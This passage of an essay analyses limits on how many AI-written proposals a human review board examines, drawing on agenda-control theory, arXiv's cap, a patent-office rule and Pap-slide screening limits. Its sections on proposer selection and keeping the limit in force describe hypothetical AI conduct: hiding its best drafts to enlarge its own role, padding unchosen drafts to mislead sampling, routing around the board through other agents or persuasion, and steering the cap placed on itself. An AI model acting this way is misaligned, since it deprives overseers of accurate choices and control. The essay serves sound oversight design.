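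Planting flawed proposals helps to tell these explanations apart. Someone outside the reviewing team adds proposals with known flaws to the queue without telling the reviewers, counts how many they catch, and withdraws any they miss before those take effect.

| Dwell time | Override rate | Planted faults caught | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | Steady | The proposals have improved | Keep the limit, or try raising it |
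| Falling | Falling | Falling | The checkers are rushing | Lower the limit |
| Steady | Falling | Falling | The checkers approve out of habit | Rotate or retrain them before changing the limit |
| Rising | Steady | Steady | Each proposal takes longer to check | Lower the limit to match the hours available |

The test takes a long time to give a precise result. If the board plants 20 faults and its members catch 16, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 faults and 64 catches, the range narrows to between 70% and 87%. A board that reviews 90 proposals a week and uses four of those places for planted faults would need 20 weeks to reach 80, and its AI system may have changed by then.

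The people who set the limit shouldn't gain from changing it. Whoever runs the AI system benefits from a high limit, checkers have less work under a low one, and an office funded by fees may admit however many proposals bring in the most money. An internal auditor who also plants the faults used to test the checkers would be a better choice. The checkers would supply the records, and the proposers could challenge them. The auditor could review the limit on a published schedule, such as every quarter, and change it sooner if the catch rate for planted faults fell sharply.

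Even an honest auditor may not know the capacity in advance. ACL Rolling Review can count its reviewers only several days after the deadline, once it has checked which authors are qualified, so authors who enter its lottery can't know their chances when they submit. The board can announce next week's capacity before anyone starts drafting, because its members' hours are on a rota.

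## What a limit can and cannot check in a more capable proposer

*The Federalist 62*, a defence of the proposed US Senate published in February 1788, argues that choosing one's own lawmakers is of little use "if the laws be so voluminous that they cannot be read". James Madison, who probably wrote it, thought American governments were especially prone to making too many laws, too easily.

Madison's remedy was to require a second body's consent for every law, which makes laws harder to pass. States would have equal votes in the Senate and seats in proportion to their population in the House. A corrupt scheme would then have to win over both bodies, which Madison thought less likely the more they differed. He admitted that the check might sometimes do harm, since it can also stop good laws.

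### A limit among other checks

Some recent designs divide power among AI agents in a similar way. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), AI agents propose actions, a fixed program decides according to policies that people have signed, and a third component issues permission to act. The writing system in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) has two AI checkers. One verifies the facts using the draft and its sources, while the other judges the argument using only the draft and the assignment. Neither has to be good at everything, because each checks something the other can't.

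Such checks fail if the agents help one another get past them. According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a person can't approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Adding a supervisor doesn't guarantee good supervision either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. With newer models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as chief executive, the system did much better than before in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

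A cap only counts proposals, so it may still work when a more capable proposer can get its proposals past the other checks. But it guarantees only that no more than 100 proposals arrive.

A cap also gives members time to form their own views. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research finding that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their minds. A member with an hour can spend the first 15 minutes on the problem before opening the proposed solution, which is hardly possible with six minutes. But the cap doesn't make anyone work this way, and a member who reads the AI system's recommendation first may just agree with it, even with an hour to review it.

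### Too little time or too little understanding

Members may approve a proposal without really checking it because they lack the time or the knowledge to check it. A limit can only give them more time.

Madison similarly wrote that good government needs both loyalty to the people's happiness and knowledge of how to achieve it, and that American lawmakers had failed mostly in knowledge. He wanted some lawmakers to serve long enough to study the subject, and he didn't expect fewer laws to cure their lack of knowledge.

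Suppose that 100 flawed proposals reach the board over some months. With enough time, members could recognise the flaws in 60 of them, but not in the other 40, however long they had. If an hour's review catches 80% of the recognisable flaws, the board stops 48 of the 100. Now suppose a more capable AI system makes subtler mistakes, and members could recognise the flaws in only ten of its 100 flawed proposals. With the same limit in force and the same hour spent on each proposal, the board stops only eight.

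An organisation can estimate how many of the faults its reviewers miss are due to haste. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what an evaluation finds with enough time and resources. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted faults at their usual pace and 55 without time pressure, haste explains 35 of the misses. The other 45 need another remedy, such as expert reviewers, a small trial of the change, or a rule against approving proposals that no reviewer understands. That rule would block the best proposals if no reviewer understood them. The test also overestimates reviewers' competence, because it includes only faults that somebody understood well enough to plant.

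Reviewers can also become less competent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI systems gradually erodes the skills needed for it, because people do less of the work that built them. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so it can't show how quickly a review board would lose its judgment.

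A limit could slow this decline if the organisation used the time well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves, partly to keep their skills up. In the ten hours a week that a cap of 90 leaves free, members could work through a few problems without the AI system.

### An honest proposer with 1,000 good ideas

Suppose all 1,000 of the AI system's weekly proposals would benefit the organisation. A cap of 100 would then hold back 900 improvements a week and catch no flaws, because there are none. If the board knew that every proposal was beneficial, it could stop reviewing them.

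There would still be some reason to go slowly, because changes that are good separately can conflict. 1,000 proposals form 499,500 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so cutting the number of proposals to a tenth cuts the number of pairs that could conflict to about a hundredth. The changes still accumulate over the year, but members can see how the early ones work before adding more.

People also have to live with the changes. Madison objected to "a continual change even of good measures", because merchants and farmers can't plan when the rules keep changing. He added that constant change favours the few who can follow each new rule and work out its consequences, which today would include anyone with a good AI system.

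Both arguments are about how fast changes take effect. The board could address both by approving 1,000 proposals and introducing the changes gradually, without limiting how many proposals the AI system submits.

In practice, an honest proposer also makes mistakes. Naito gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. Naito concludes that the system has become more dangerous even though each review is more accurate. That is right if only the absolute number of disasters matters, as may be the case with drugs. For most of the board's proposals, the rough tripling of useful approvals would also matter.

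### A proposer that chooses what the board sees

Suppose the AI system writes 1,000 drafts and picks the 100 that the board will read. Two hundred of the drafts would help the organisation a great deal. The other 800 would help it slightly, mostly by giving the AI system more to do. If the system submits 100 of those 800, the board will never see the 200 best drafts. It can review every proposal it receives perfectly and still approve them all, since each is better than nothing.

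Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled how much power this sort of control can give. An official who wants the largest possible budget puts one figure to a vote. If the voters reject it, the budget falls back to a level the law has already fixed. Voters will accept a larger budget than they want if the fallback is bad enough.

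Suppose the board member with the deciding vote wants to spend £10 million on a project, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. With an ideal budget m and a lower fallback q, the proposer can get as much as

2m − q.

| Budget if the board refuses | Most the board will accept |
|---|---|
| £8 million | £12 million |
| £4 million | £16 million |
| Nothing | £20 million |

The voters in this model know exactly what they are voting on, so more careful review wouldn't reduce the proposer's power. The proposer also knows exactly what the voters will accept. That was a strong assumption about the school superintendents Romer and Rosenthal had in mind, but it's more plausible for an AI system with records of every board vote.

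A cap on proposals can make this worse. If the board refuses £16 million and the AI system has no proposals left, a cheaper version may have to wait until next week or longer, leaving the organisation with the fallback until then. The cap also gives the AI system an excuse for leaving alternatives out.

But a cap forces the system to choose, and its choices reveal its priorities. A system that submits all 1,000 of its drafts reveals little about them. If it can submit only 100 and uses 60 of those to enlarge its own role while a known security hole goes unrepaired, the board can see that something is wrong.

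This works better if members can see what the system left out. The organisation could keep all the drafts, and the board could fill 20 of its 100 places each week by drawing at random from those the system didn't choose. After five weeks, the board would have reviewed 400 drafts that the system chose and 100 random ones. If members approved 30% of the chosen drafts and 50% of the random ones, they would have good evidence that the system's priorities differed from theirs. But sampling can't reveal an idea that the system never wrote down. A system that could predict the sampling might also add weak drafts to the ones it didn't choose, which would make its selection look better.

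### Places for rivals

The board could also give some of the proposal slots to its own members or to a competing AI system. If the main system asks for £16 million when the fallback is £4 million, a rival can offer the same project for £10 million, and the deciding member will prefer it. In *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2013) note that the standard models of legislatures give the minority party no procedural rights, and they find important exceptions to those models' conclusions once it has some.

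Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to set the agenda would bring the outcome fully back to what the middle voter wants. They also saw an advantage in a single take-it-or-leave-it vote, which always produces a decision. With several options, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so voting may not settle on one.

More recent theory is encouraging about rival AI systems. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that, under certain conditions, a person who consults several systems with different wrong goals can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned system. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to the person's own:

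|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε.

Here u is how good an outcome is for the person, each U is how good it is by one system's goals, the weights w are not negative, c is a constant and ε is a small error. The condition has to hold for every action and every state of the world. In the paper's example, a doctor consults medical AI systems that each favour a different drug company. Every drug has only one maker, so the favouritism cancels out if all the companies take part. If every system also favoured prescribing more drugs, that shared bias wouldn't cancel out.

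In one version of the result, the person tests all the systems and then works only with the best one. The board could similarly give most of next quarter's places to the system whose earlier proposals turned out best.

Competition for an audience's approval can also make a model's output more harmful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the messages that simulated customers, voters and social media users preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. In one model's social media posts, the share with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the simulated users preferred its posts to the original model's about 57.5% of the time.

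These results are compatible because they involve very different choosers. Collina and colleagues assume a person who can work out how well each system serves them, while El and Zou's audiences chose between two messages by reading them. Rival proposers should therefore help a board that can tell how proposals turned out, but may harm one that approves whatever sounds best. The rivals also need to differ enough from each other, since systems with the same blind spots or bias give the board little choice.

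### One proposal that outweighs the rest

A cap does nothing about a single proposal whose effects are larger than those of all the others combined. Suppose 99 of the week's proposals could each cost the organisation at most £10,000, and the hundredth could cost it £100 million. If members spend an hour on each, 99% of their time goes to less than 1% of the possible loss.

Reviewers should spend more time on the hundredth proposal, but they may not recognise it. Naito's cost score wouldn't help, because it estimates how much work a proposal takes to read, not its consequences. A one-sentence proposal to let the AI system approve its own minor changes could get a low score.

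Organisations already face a version of this when they decide whether to deploy a general-purpose agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the assessor has to approve a system whose possible activities nobody can list. It mentions that the organisation could require approval for the agent's plans rather than for the agent itself. The organisation would then make many smaller decisions instead of one very large one, and a limit on proposals would be useful again.

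Some decisions, such as whether to sell a company, can't be split into smaller ones. For these, a waiting period is more useful than a cap because it gives people who know more than the board time to review the proposal. If they can't judge it either, waiting longer won't help, and the board has to decide whether to trust the AI system without being able to check its proposal.

### Keeping the limit in force

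All of this assumes that the AI system can't change the limit or the count of what it has submitted. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, the policies are stored where the agents can't edit them, and two people have to sign any change. It also helps if enforcement doesn't depend on a busy person noticing a problem. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, includes automatic freezes that halt suspect activity even if the people in charge fail to respond.

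Related agents have to share one allowance, or each copy of a system will add another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking every agent to a named owner, which would let the board count proposals by owner. This doesn't settle how to treat two departments whose systems use the same underlying model, since the systems have separate owners but may well push the board in the same direction.

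The system's important actions also have to go through the board. A cap on proposals does little if the system can ask another agent with wider permissions to do the same thing. An agent may also gain new tools after the organisation has written its rules, so the board's proposals may cover a shrinking share of what the agent can do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends checking an agent's authority at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task. No permission system covers persuasion, though, so an AI system can still bypass the board if it can convince a manager to make a change personally.

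### Who sets the pace

*AgentCity* distinguishes the rules that govern agents, which people set, from everyday matters such as budgets and deadlines, which the agents may settle among themselves. A cap on proposals belongs with the rules. But the people who set the cap will want advice, and their best-informed adviser may be the most capable AI system, which is also the one the cap restrains.

Agenda control then applies to the cap itself. Suppose board members want a cap of 100 proposals a week, and dislike a cap that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If the cap lapses every year and no proposals can enter until the board agrees on a new one, the AI system could get them to accept a cap as high as 200, since for them 200 is no worse than zero. If the old cap of 90 stays in force until they change it, the most they would accept is 110.

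Romer and Rosenthal warned of something similar in the 1970s, when Congress was considering a plan to cut waste by reviewing every federal programme from a base of zero. They thought the plan could strengthen the agencies instead, because nobody would let an important programme's budget fall to nothing. They thought this was more likely if committees swamped with reviews became lax.

Members can partly protect themselves by writing down their own figure before they read the AI system's, and by asking a rival system to argue for a lower one. They can also check claims about the past, such as how many useful proposals the cap delayed last year. A forecast of the harm the cap will cause next year is much harder to check, and the AI system's forecast may be right.

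The board could raise the cap to 110 for a six-month trial, find the extra hours for review, and return to 90 if members began to miss more of the planted faults. The trial would answer the question about review better than any adviser could, as long as the organisation was still willing to return to 90 after six months of planning around 110.

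## What limits cost and why they get lifted

Once people count on the extra 20 proposals a week, they will resist a return to 90. Every limit disadvantages some people, which gives them a reason to press for its removal.

### Proposals that arrive late or never

Delaying a good proposal with a waiting period usually costs much less than keeping it out with a cap. Suppose a change to a program would save £1,000 a week until the organisation replaces the program in two years, for a total of £104,000. A two-week wait loses £2,000, or about 2%. If the change never gets a place under the cap, the organisation loses the full amount. When people write the proposals, a cap may only delay their work, because they can catch up in slack months. An AI system that can write 1,000 proposals every week has no slack months, so most of what the cap keeps out will stay out.

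Delay does far more harm when something is already going wrong. If an unrepaired security hole has a 1% chance each day of letting in an attack that costs £1 million, waiting two weeks to repair it costs about £131,000 on average. Attackers who use AI to look for such holes don't need a board's approval. The board can exempt urgent repairs, but only if somebody recognises them as urgent.

Work can also move to places without limits. A department that has used up its allowance might put the AI system's ideas into a spreadsheet or a staff handbook, where they need no approval. In the earlier example, the hurried board missed 16 flaws a week. The board with a limit missed 0.4, and another 18 were in the excess proposals it turned away. If half of those proposals took effect elsewhere without review, the organisation would end up with 9.4 flaws a week, still fewer than 16. If more than about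 87% of them did, it would have been better off with no limit and hurried reviews.

Public institutions can push work onto one another in the same way. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, notes that several journals and conferences now have their own caps, and that OSF Preprints, another preprint server, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025. Each new restriction leaves authors fewer places to submit and probably increases the load on those still open.

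### The dispute over arXiv's cap

Avasthi makes the fullest case against arXiv's limit of two papers a month. Before AI, authors could submit only as many papers as they had time to write. arXiv's limit is instead based on how much its volunteers can read, so their capacity now determines how much science enters the record. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may move from one question to the next in days. Avasthi still considers this human science because people choose the questions and judge the results, and expects the fastest researchers to reach the limit first.

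Avasthi also thinks the cap burdens the wrong people. arXiv says a fairly small share of authors cause much of the strain, yet the cap applies to everyone in every field. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while the total only doubled. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating submitters, but a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work may not think of doing this, and a student posting the chapters of a thesis may have nobody to rotate with.

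Avasthi also does not accept that small papers are a problem. A single figure with its data, or an experiment that failed, can help another laboratory months before a polished paper would appear. Avasthi would have machines do more of the checking instead of imposing a cap. Submissions that link their claims to raw data, code and laboratory records would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look.

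Cutts replies that scientific publication is not the same thing as progress, and compares the cap to a pen-pal app that delays letters longer the farther they have to travel. Cutts wrote those letters more carefully because any correction would be delayed too. This is an anecdote about letters, and scientists may respond differently, but journal editors who cap submissions hope to encourage the same care.

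Cutts reports that arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators and received 17,271 papers in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the number of moderators hasn't changed, each handled about 58 papers on average that month and about 135 in September 2026. At five minutes a paper, 135 papers take more than 11 hours of unpaid work.

Unreviewed papers are also less useful to readers, who have to check the work themselves. If a moderator spends ten minutes rejecting a worthless paper that 100 people would each have spent five minutes on, the rejection saves more than eight hours. Unreliable papers can do worse than waste time. Naito recalls that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial of hydroxychloroquine because of a paper whose data nobody could verify. But arXiv's moderators enforce minimum standards and don't verify data, so giving them more time would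 prevent few errors of that kind.

arXiv tried narrower measures before it capped everyone. Gault reports that in late 2025 it stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers, citing low-effort work by language models, and that in May 2026 it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit AI slop. Submissions still reached a record in September. arXiv also wants better tools, so the dispute is largely about what to do until they exist. Avasthi is on firmer ground in complaining that arXiv gave no criteria for lifting the cap, only a promise to monitor and adjust.

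The monthly cap is a small inconvenience for most authors. The laboratory can post two papers now and the third at the start of next month, or have a co-author submit the third today. A student with five chapters and no co-authors would finish within about two months. The cap applies only to new submissions, so authors can add a small result to an existing paper by posting a new version.

Naito cites research in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%. Someone who used to post four papers a year would post five to eight, far below the 24 that the cap allows. The cap most hurts people who produce more than two good papers a month and have nobody else to submit some of them. They are rare now, but won't be for long if Avasthi is right about how AI is changing research.

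### When later stages already hold work back

A cap does less harm than it seems to if most of the proposals it excludes would have stalled later anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

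The table combines the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

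Commits rose by about 180% and releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, so most of the gap remains.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, though hardly at all on one marketplace, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

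To explain the pattern, the study treats code and human effort as complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. It estimates an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. At zero, extra code would add nothing without extra human effort, while at one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of people. If the amount of code grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that output at the next stage grows by a factor of

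(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3).

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which output would rise if the amount of code rose by 1%. Suppose θ is one half. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by almost 26%, and no amount of code raises output by more than 26%. A cap that cut the amount of code from ten times the old level to twice the old level would remove 80% of the code but only about 4% of the output.

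The board's limit could have a similarly small effect. It blocks 900 of 1,000 proposals a week, but if the organisation's staff can test and introduce only 130 approved changes a week, the limit reduces the number introduced by about 30.

That calculation holds only if the later stages stay slow. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer advises organisations to move people to the end of the process and to use AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. A firm that takes this advice can use more proposals, so it loses more by capping them. Newer models may also need less review, or do more of the later work themselves. The calculation also counts changes without weighing their value, so it would understate the loss if one of the 30 lost changes would have repaired the payment system.

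### When a firm lifts its limit

Suppose a firm gains g by lifting its limit. The expected harm to everyone is H, and the firm bears a share s of that harm. If it considers only its own interests, it lifts the limit when

g > s × H.

If lifting a limit gains a firm 10 and causes a harm of 30, of which the firm bears one fifth, the firm weighs 10 against 6 and lifts the limit. It ends up 4 better off and other people lose 24, for a net loss of 20.

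Competition can push firms into lifting limits that they would all prefer to keep. Suppose 6 of the 10 comes from customers the firm takes from a rival, and the rival has the same choice. The table shows how the firm fares after paying its share of the harm from its own proposals.

| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival lifts its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its limit | 0 | −6 |
| Firm lifts its limit | 4 | −2 |

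The firm is better off by 4 if it lifts the limit, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both lift their limits and each ends up 2 worse off than if both had kept them. Stock traders who paid for ever faster links were in a similar position.

Liability makes the firm bear more of the harm, and in the first example the firm keeps the limit once it bears more than a third. But courts can't collect more than a firm has. If the expected harm of 30 comes from a 1% chance of 3,000 in harm, and the firm has assets of 500, full liability costs it only 5 on average, and it lifts the limit. Compulsory insurance for the full 3,000 would help, because the insurer would charge for the risk. Liability is also weak when harm is hard to trace. If victims could prove the cause in only three cases out of ten, full liability would cost the firm 9, and it would still lift the limit.

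A common rule can protect both firms from the outcome in which each loses 2, so both have a reason to support it. Each would still gain 4 by secretly breaking the rule, so the expected penalty must be more than 4. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 40.

Customers who value review can have the same effect without a rule. If lifting the limit would drive away business worth 5, the firm's gain falls from 10 to 5, which is less than its share of the harm, which is 6. This works only if customers can tell whether the firm reviews its work. The firm could publish the share of planted faults its checkers catch and have an outside auditor confirm the figure.

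The same reasoning can keep a limit in place for too long. Suppose an official would get a tenth of the blame for any harm but only a hundredth of the credit for any gain. If lifting the limit would bring society a gain of 100 and a harm of 30, the official would expect 1 in credit and 3 in blame, so the official would keep the limit and society would miss a net gain of 70. A public agency may therefore keep a limit years after a firm facing competition would have dropped it, and sometimes dropping it would have been the right decision.

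### The patent office's limit on claims

In August 2007 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued a rule limiting how much each applicant could ask its examiners to read. Applicants who wanted more than five independent claims, or more than 25 claims in total, would have had to search for earlier inventions and explain why their claims still deserved a patent. The rule also restricted continuing applications, which let applicants seek more claims to something they had described in an earlier application.

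Opponents, including the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, challenged the rule in court. A federal judge blocked it on 31 October 2007, the day before it was due to take effect, and made the order permanent in April 2008 (Noonan, 2009).

The office did better on appeal. According to USPTO's *Changes to Practice for Continued Examination Filings* (2009), a panel of judges found that the office had the authority to make rules of this kind, but that the provisions on continuing applications conflicted with the patent statute. The full court then set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case.

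David Kappos withdrew the rule in October 2009, before that hearing and two months after becoming the office's director. WilmerHale's *New PTO Director Responds to Complaints and Rescinds Proposed Rules* quotes him as calling the regulations "highly unpopular from the outset". In its official notice, the office said that a large part of the patent community objected to them, that circumstances had changed and that it was considering measures with wider support. Gutierrez's *A Welcome Change of Direction at the US Patent Office* praised the decision on behalf of Microsoft, which shared the office's aims and called for better examination and a smaller backlog.

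The rule never took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have improved examination. Its opponents had strong reasons to fight it, because an applicant with 60 claims could see exactly what they would lose. Better examination would have helped many people slightly, most of whom had probably never heard of the rule.

The two hours the office added to each review in 2010 took nothing away from applicants. But adding examiners' time would be a slow response to a surge like the one Naito describes in Japan. The patent office there received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Trade publications linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

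### One hundred slides a day

A US limit on how many Pap test slides one person may screen in a day has lasted much longer. The screeners, called cytotechnologists, examine cells under a microscope for signs of cancer. In the 1980s some laboratories paid them by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the limit to a 1987 newspaper report on laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Under the resulting 1988 law, nobody may screen more than 100 slides a day.

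This limit applies to the checkers, not the proposers. Doctors can send in as many slides as they like, and a laboratory that receives too many has to hire more screeners or let the slides wait. The limit also depends on the hours worked. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes. This pace applies even to someone who screens only one slide, so finishing it in four minutes would break the rule.

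Machines soon made slides harder to count. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration approved a device that directs the screener to the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal, and allowed up to 200 slides a day with it. A competing device arrived five years later with a limit of 170. Inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide when the screener saw something suspicious and then examined the whole slide. In 2010 the agencies agreed on a scale for counting slides.

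| What the screener examines | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine selects | 0.5 slides |
| The whole slide, without the machine | 1 slide |
| The selected areas and then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

If one slide in five needs both examinations, the average slide counts as 0.7, and the screener reaches 100 after about 143 slides. Paxton reports that in most studies the machines raised productivity by about 30% to 50%, so a screener who could examine 100 slides by hand could examine 130 to 150 with a machine. The scale matches those gains if between a sixth and a quarter of slides need both examinations. If nearly all slides need only the quick look, the scale lets a screener examine almost 200, which is more than those studies support.

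Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that officials had also chosen the original number without scientific backing. She said recent studies had found the test less sensitive as the volume of slides rose, and argued that regulators should first decide what sensitivity they want and then set the limit to match. If the standard is 95%, and screeners find 95% of abnormalities at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40.

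The regulation forbids laboratories from treating 100 slides as a performance target, and requires them to set a personal limit for each screener and review it every six months. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had personal limits set at the legal maximum. He had never seen a laboratory catch its own violations. Managers checked that nobody had gone over 100 slides but didn't adjust for the hours worked. A laboratory that breaks the limit has to rescreen everything the person examined that day, so the penalty corrects some of the mistakes.

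Pressure to loosen the rule has continued. In a public comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) asked for more flexibility because the limit predates automated screening. Some states have been stricter than the federal government. California allowed only 80 slides a day when Paxton wrote. In New York, the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed revising the state's own rules in August 2026.

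Moriarty credits the limit with much of the improvement in screening since 1988, which is plausible given how laboratories worked before. But the reforms also required laboratories to recheck a tenth of negative slides and to review a patient's earlier slides after finding a serious abnormality, so it is hard to know how much the limit contributed.

### Agreements among competitors

The two competing firms could solve this problem by agreeing to keep their limits, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Under antitrust law, each firm can decide on its own to produce less, but courts are very suspicious of competitors who decide this together, because cartels raise prices that way.

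An agreement on caps could raise this problem if the proposals were changes to the companies' own products, because approving fewer changes would slow improvements for customers. Companies can support the same policy for separate reasons without an agreement, but the risk of a lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage safety staff from talking to their counterparts at other companies.

An antitrust exemption for safety agreements would reduce that risk, but companies could also use it to protect their profits. Regulators could instead issue narrower guidance, for example by letting companies share methods for testing their reviewers but not plans for how much to release. If Congress imposed the limit, companies would avoid the problem because they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

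### Making a limit last

Some limits are worthwhile only if they last for years, because a limit whose effect fades quickly can do worse than extra supervision. Naito regards even a successful limit as a way to give institutions time to adapt.

A law best protects a limit from competitive pressure. The slide limit applies to every laboratory, so none can legally win business by letting its screeners rush, and government inspectors check the figures. But a law can also preserve a bad number. The basic limit of 100 slides has stayed the same through large changes in how laboratories prepare and screen them. AI systems change much faster, and a law that fixed their proposals at 100 a week might be badly wrong within a year. It would make more sense for the law to require a limit and regular tests of the checkers, and let each institution set the number.

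The institution could then tie the number to its measured capacity. For example, the board might set its weekly cap at

0.9 × hours available for review / hours needed per proposal.

Suppose the cap is 90% of the proposals that reviewers have time to check. With 100 hours of review time and one hour per proposal, the cap is 90. If proposals become harder to review and take an hour and a quarter each, the cap falls to 72 without anyone having to argue for lowering it. If the organisation then provides 150 hours, the cap rises to 108. People who want a higher cap therefore have to find more reviewers or make proposals easier to check.

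They could also get a higher cap by persuading the checkers to hurry, because shorter reviews would make the formula overstate capacity. The board can prevent this by raising the cap only if members still catch as many planted faults as before.

Publishing reasons is a weaker protection, since an institution can always publish poor ones. But it takes little effort and gives outsiders something to check. arXiv could announce that it will allow three papers a month once ordinary papers have appeared within two days for three months in a row. That would answer Avasthi's complaint about missing criteria and make it harder for arXiv to lift the cap just because authors were angry. When the patent office withdrew its rule, it cited applicants' objections and the prospect of wider agreement. Had it been required to address examination quality too, it would have had to explain what would protect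 examiners' time instead.

A formula with published tests can also lift a limit that is no longer needed. If AI checkers improved enough that members could catch the planted faults while spending only six minutes on each proposal, the board's cap would rise from 90 to 900.
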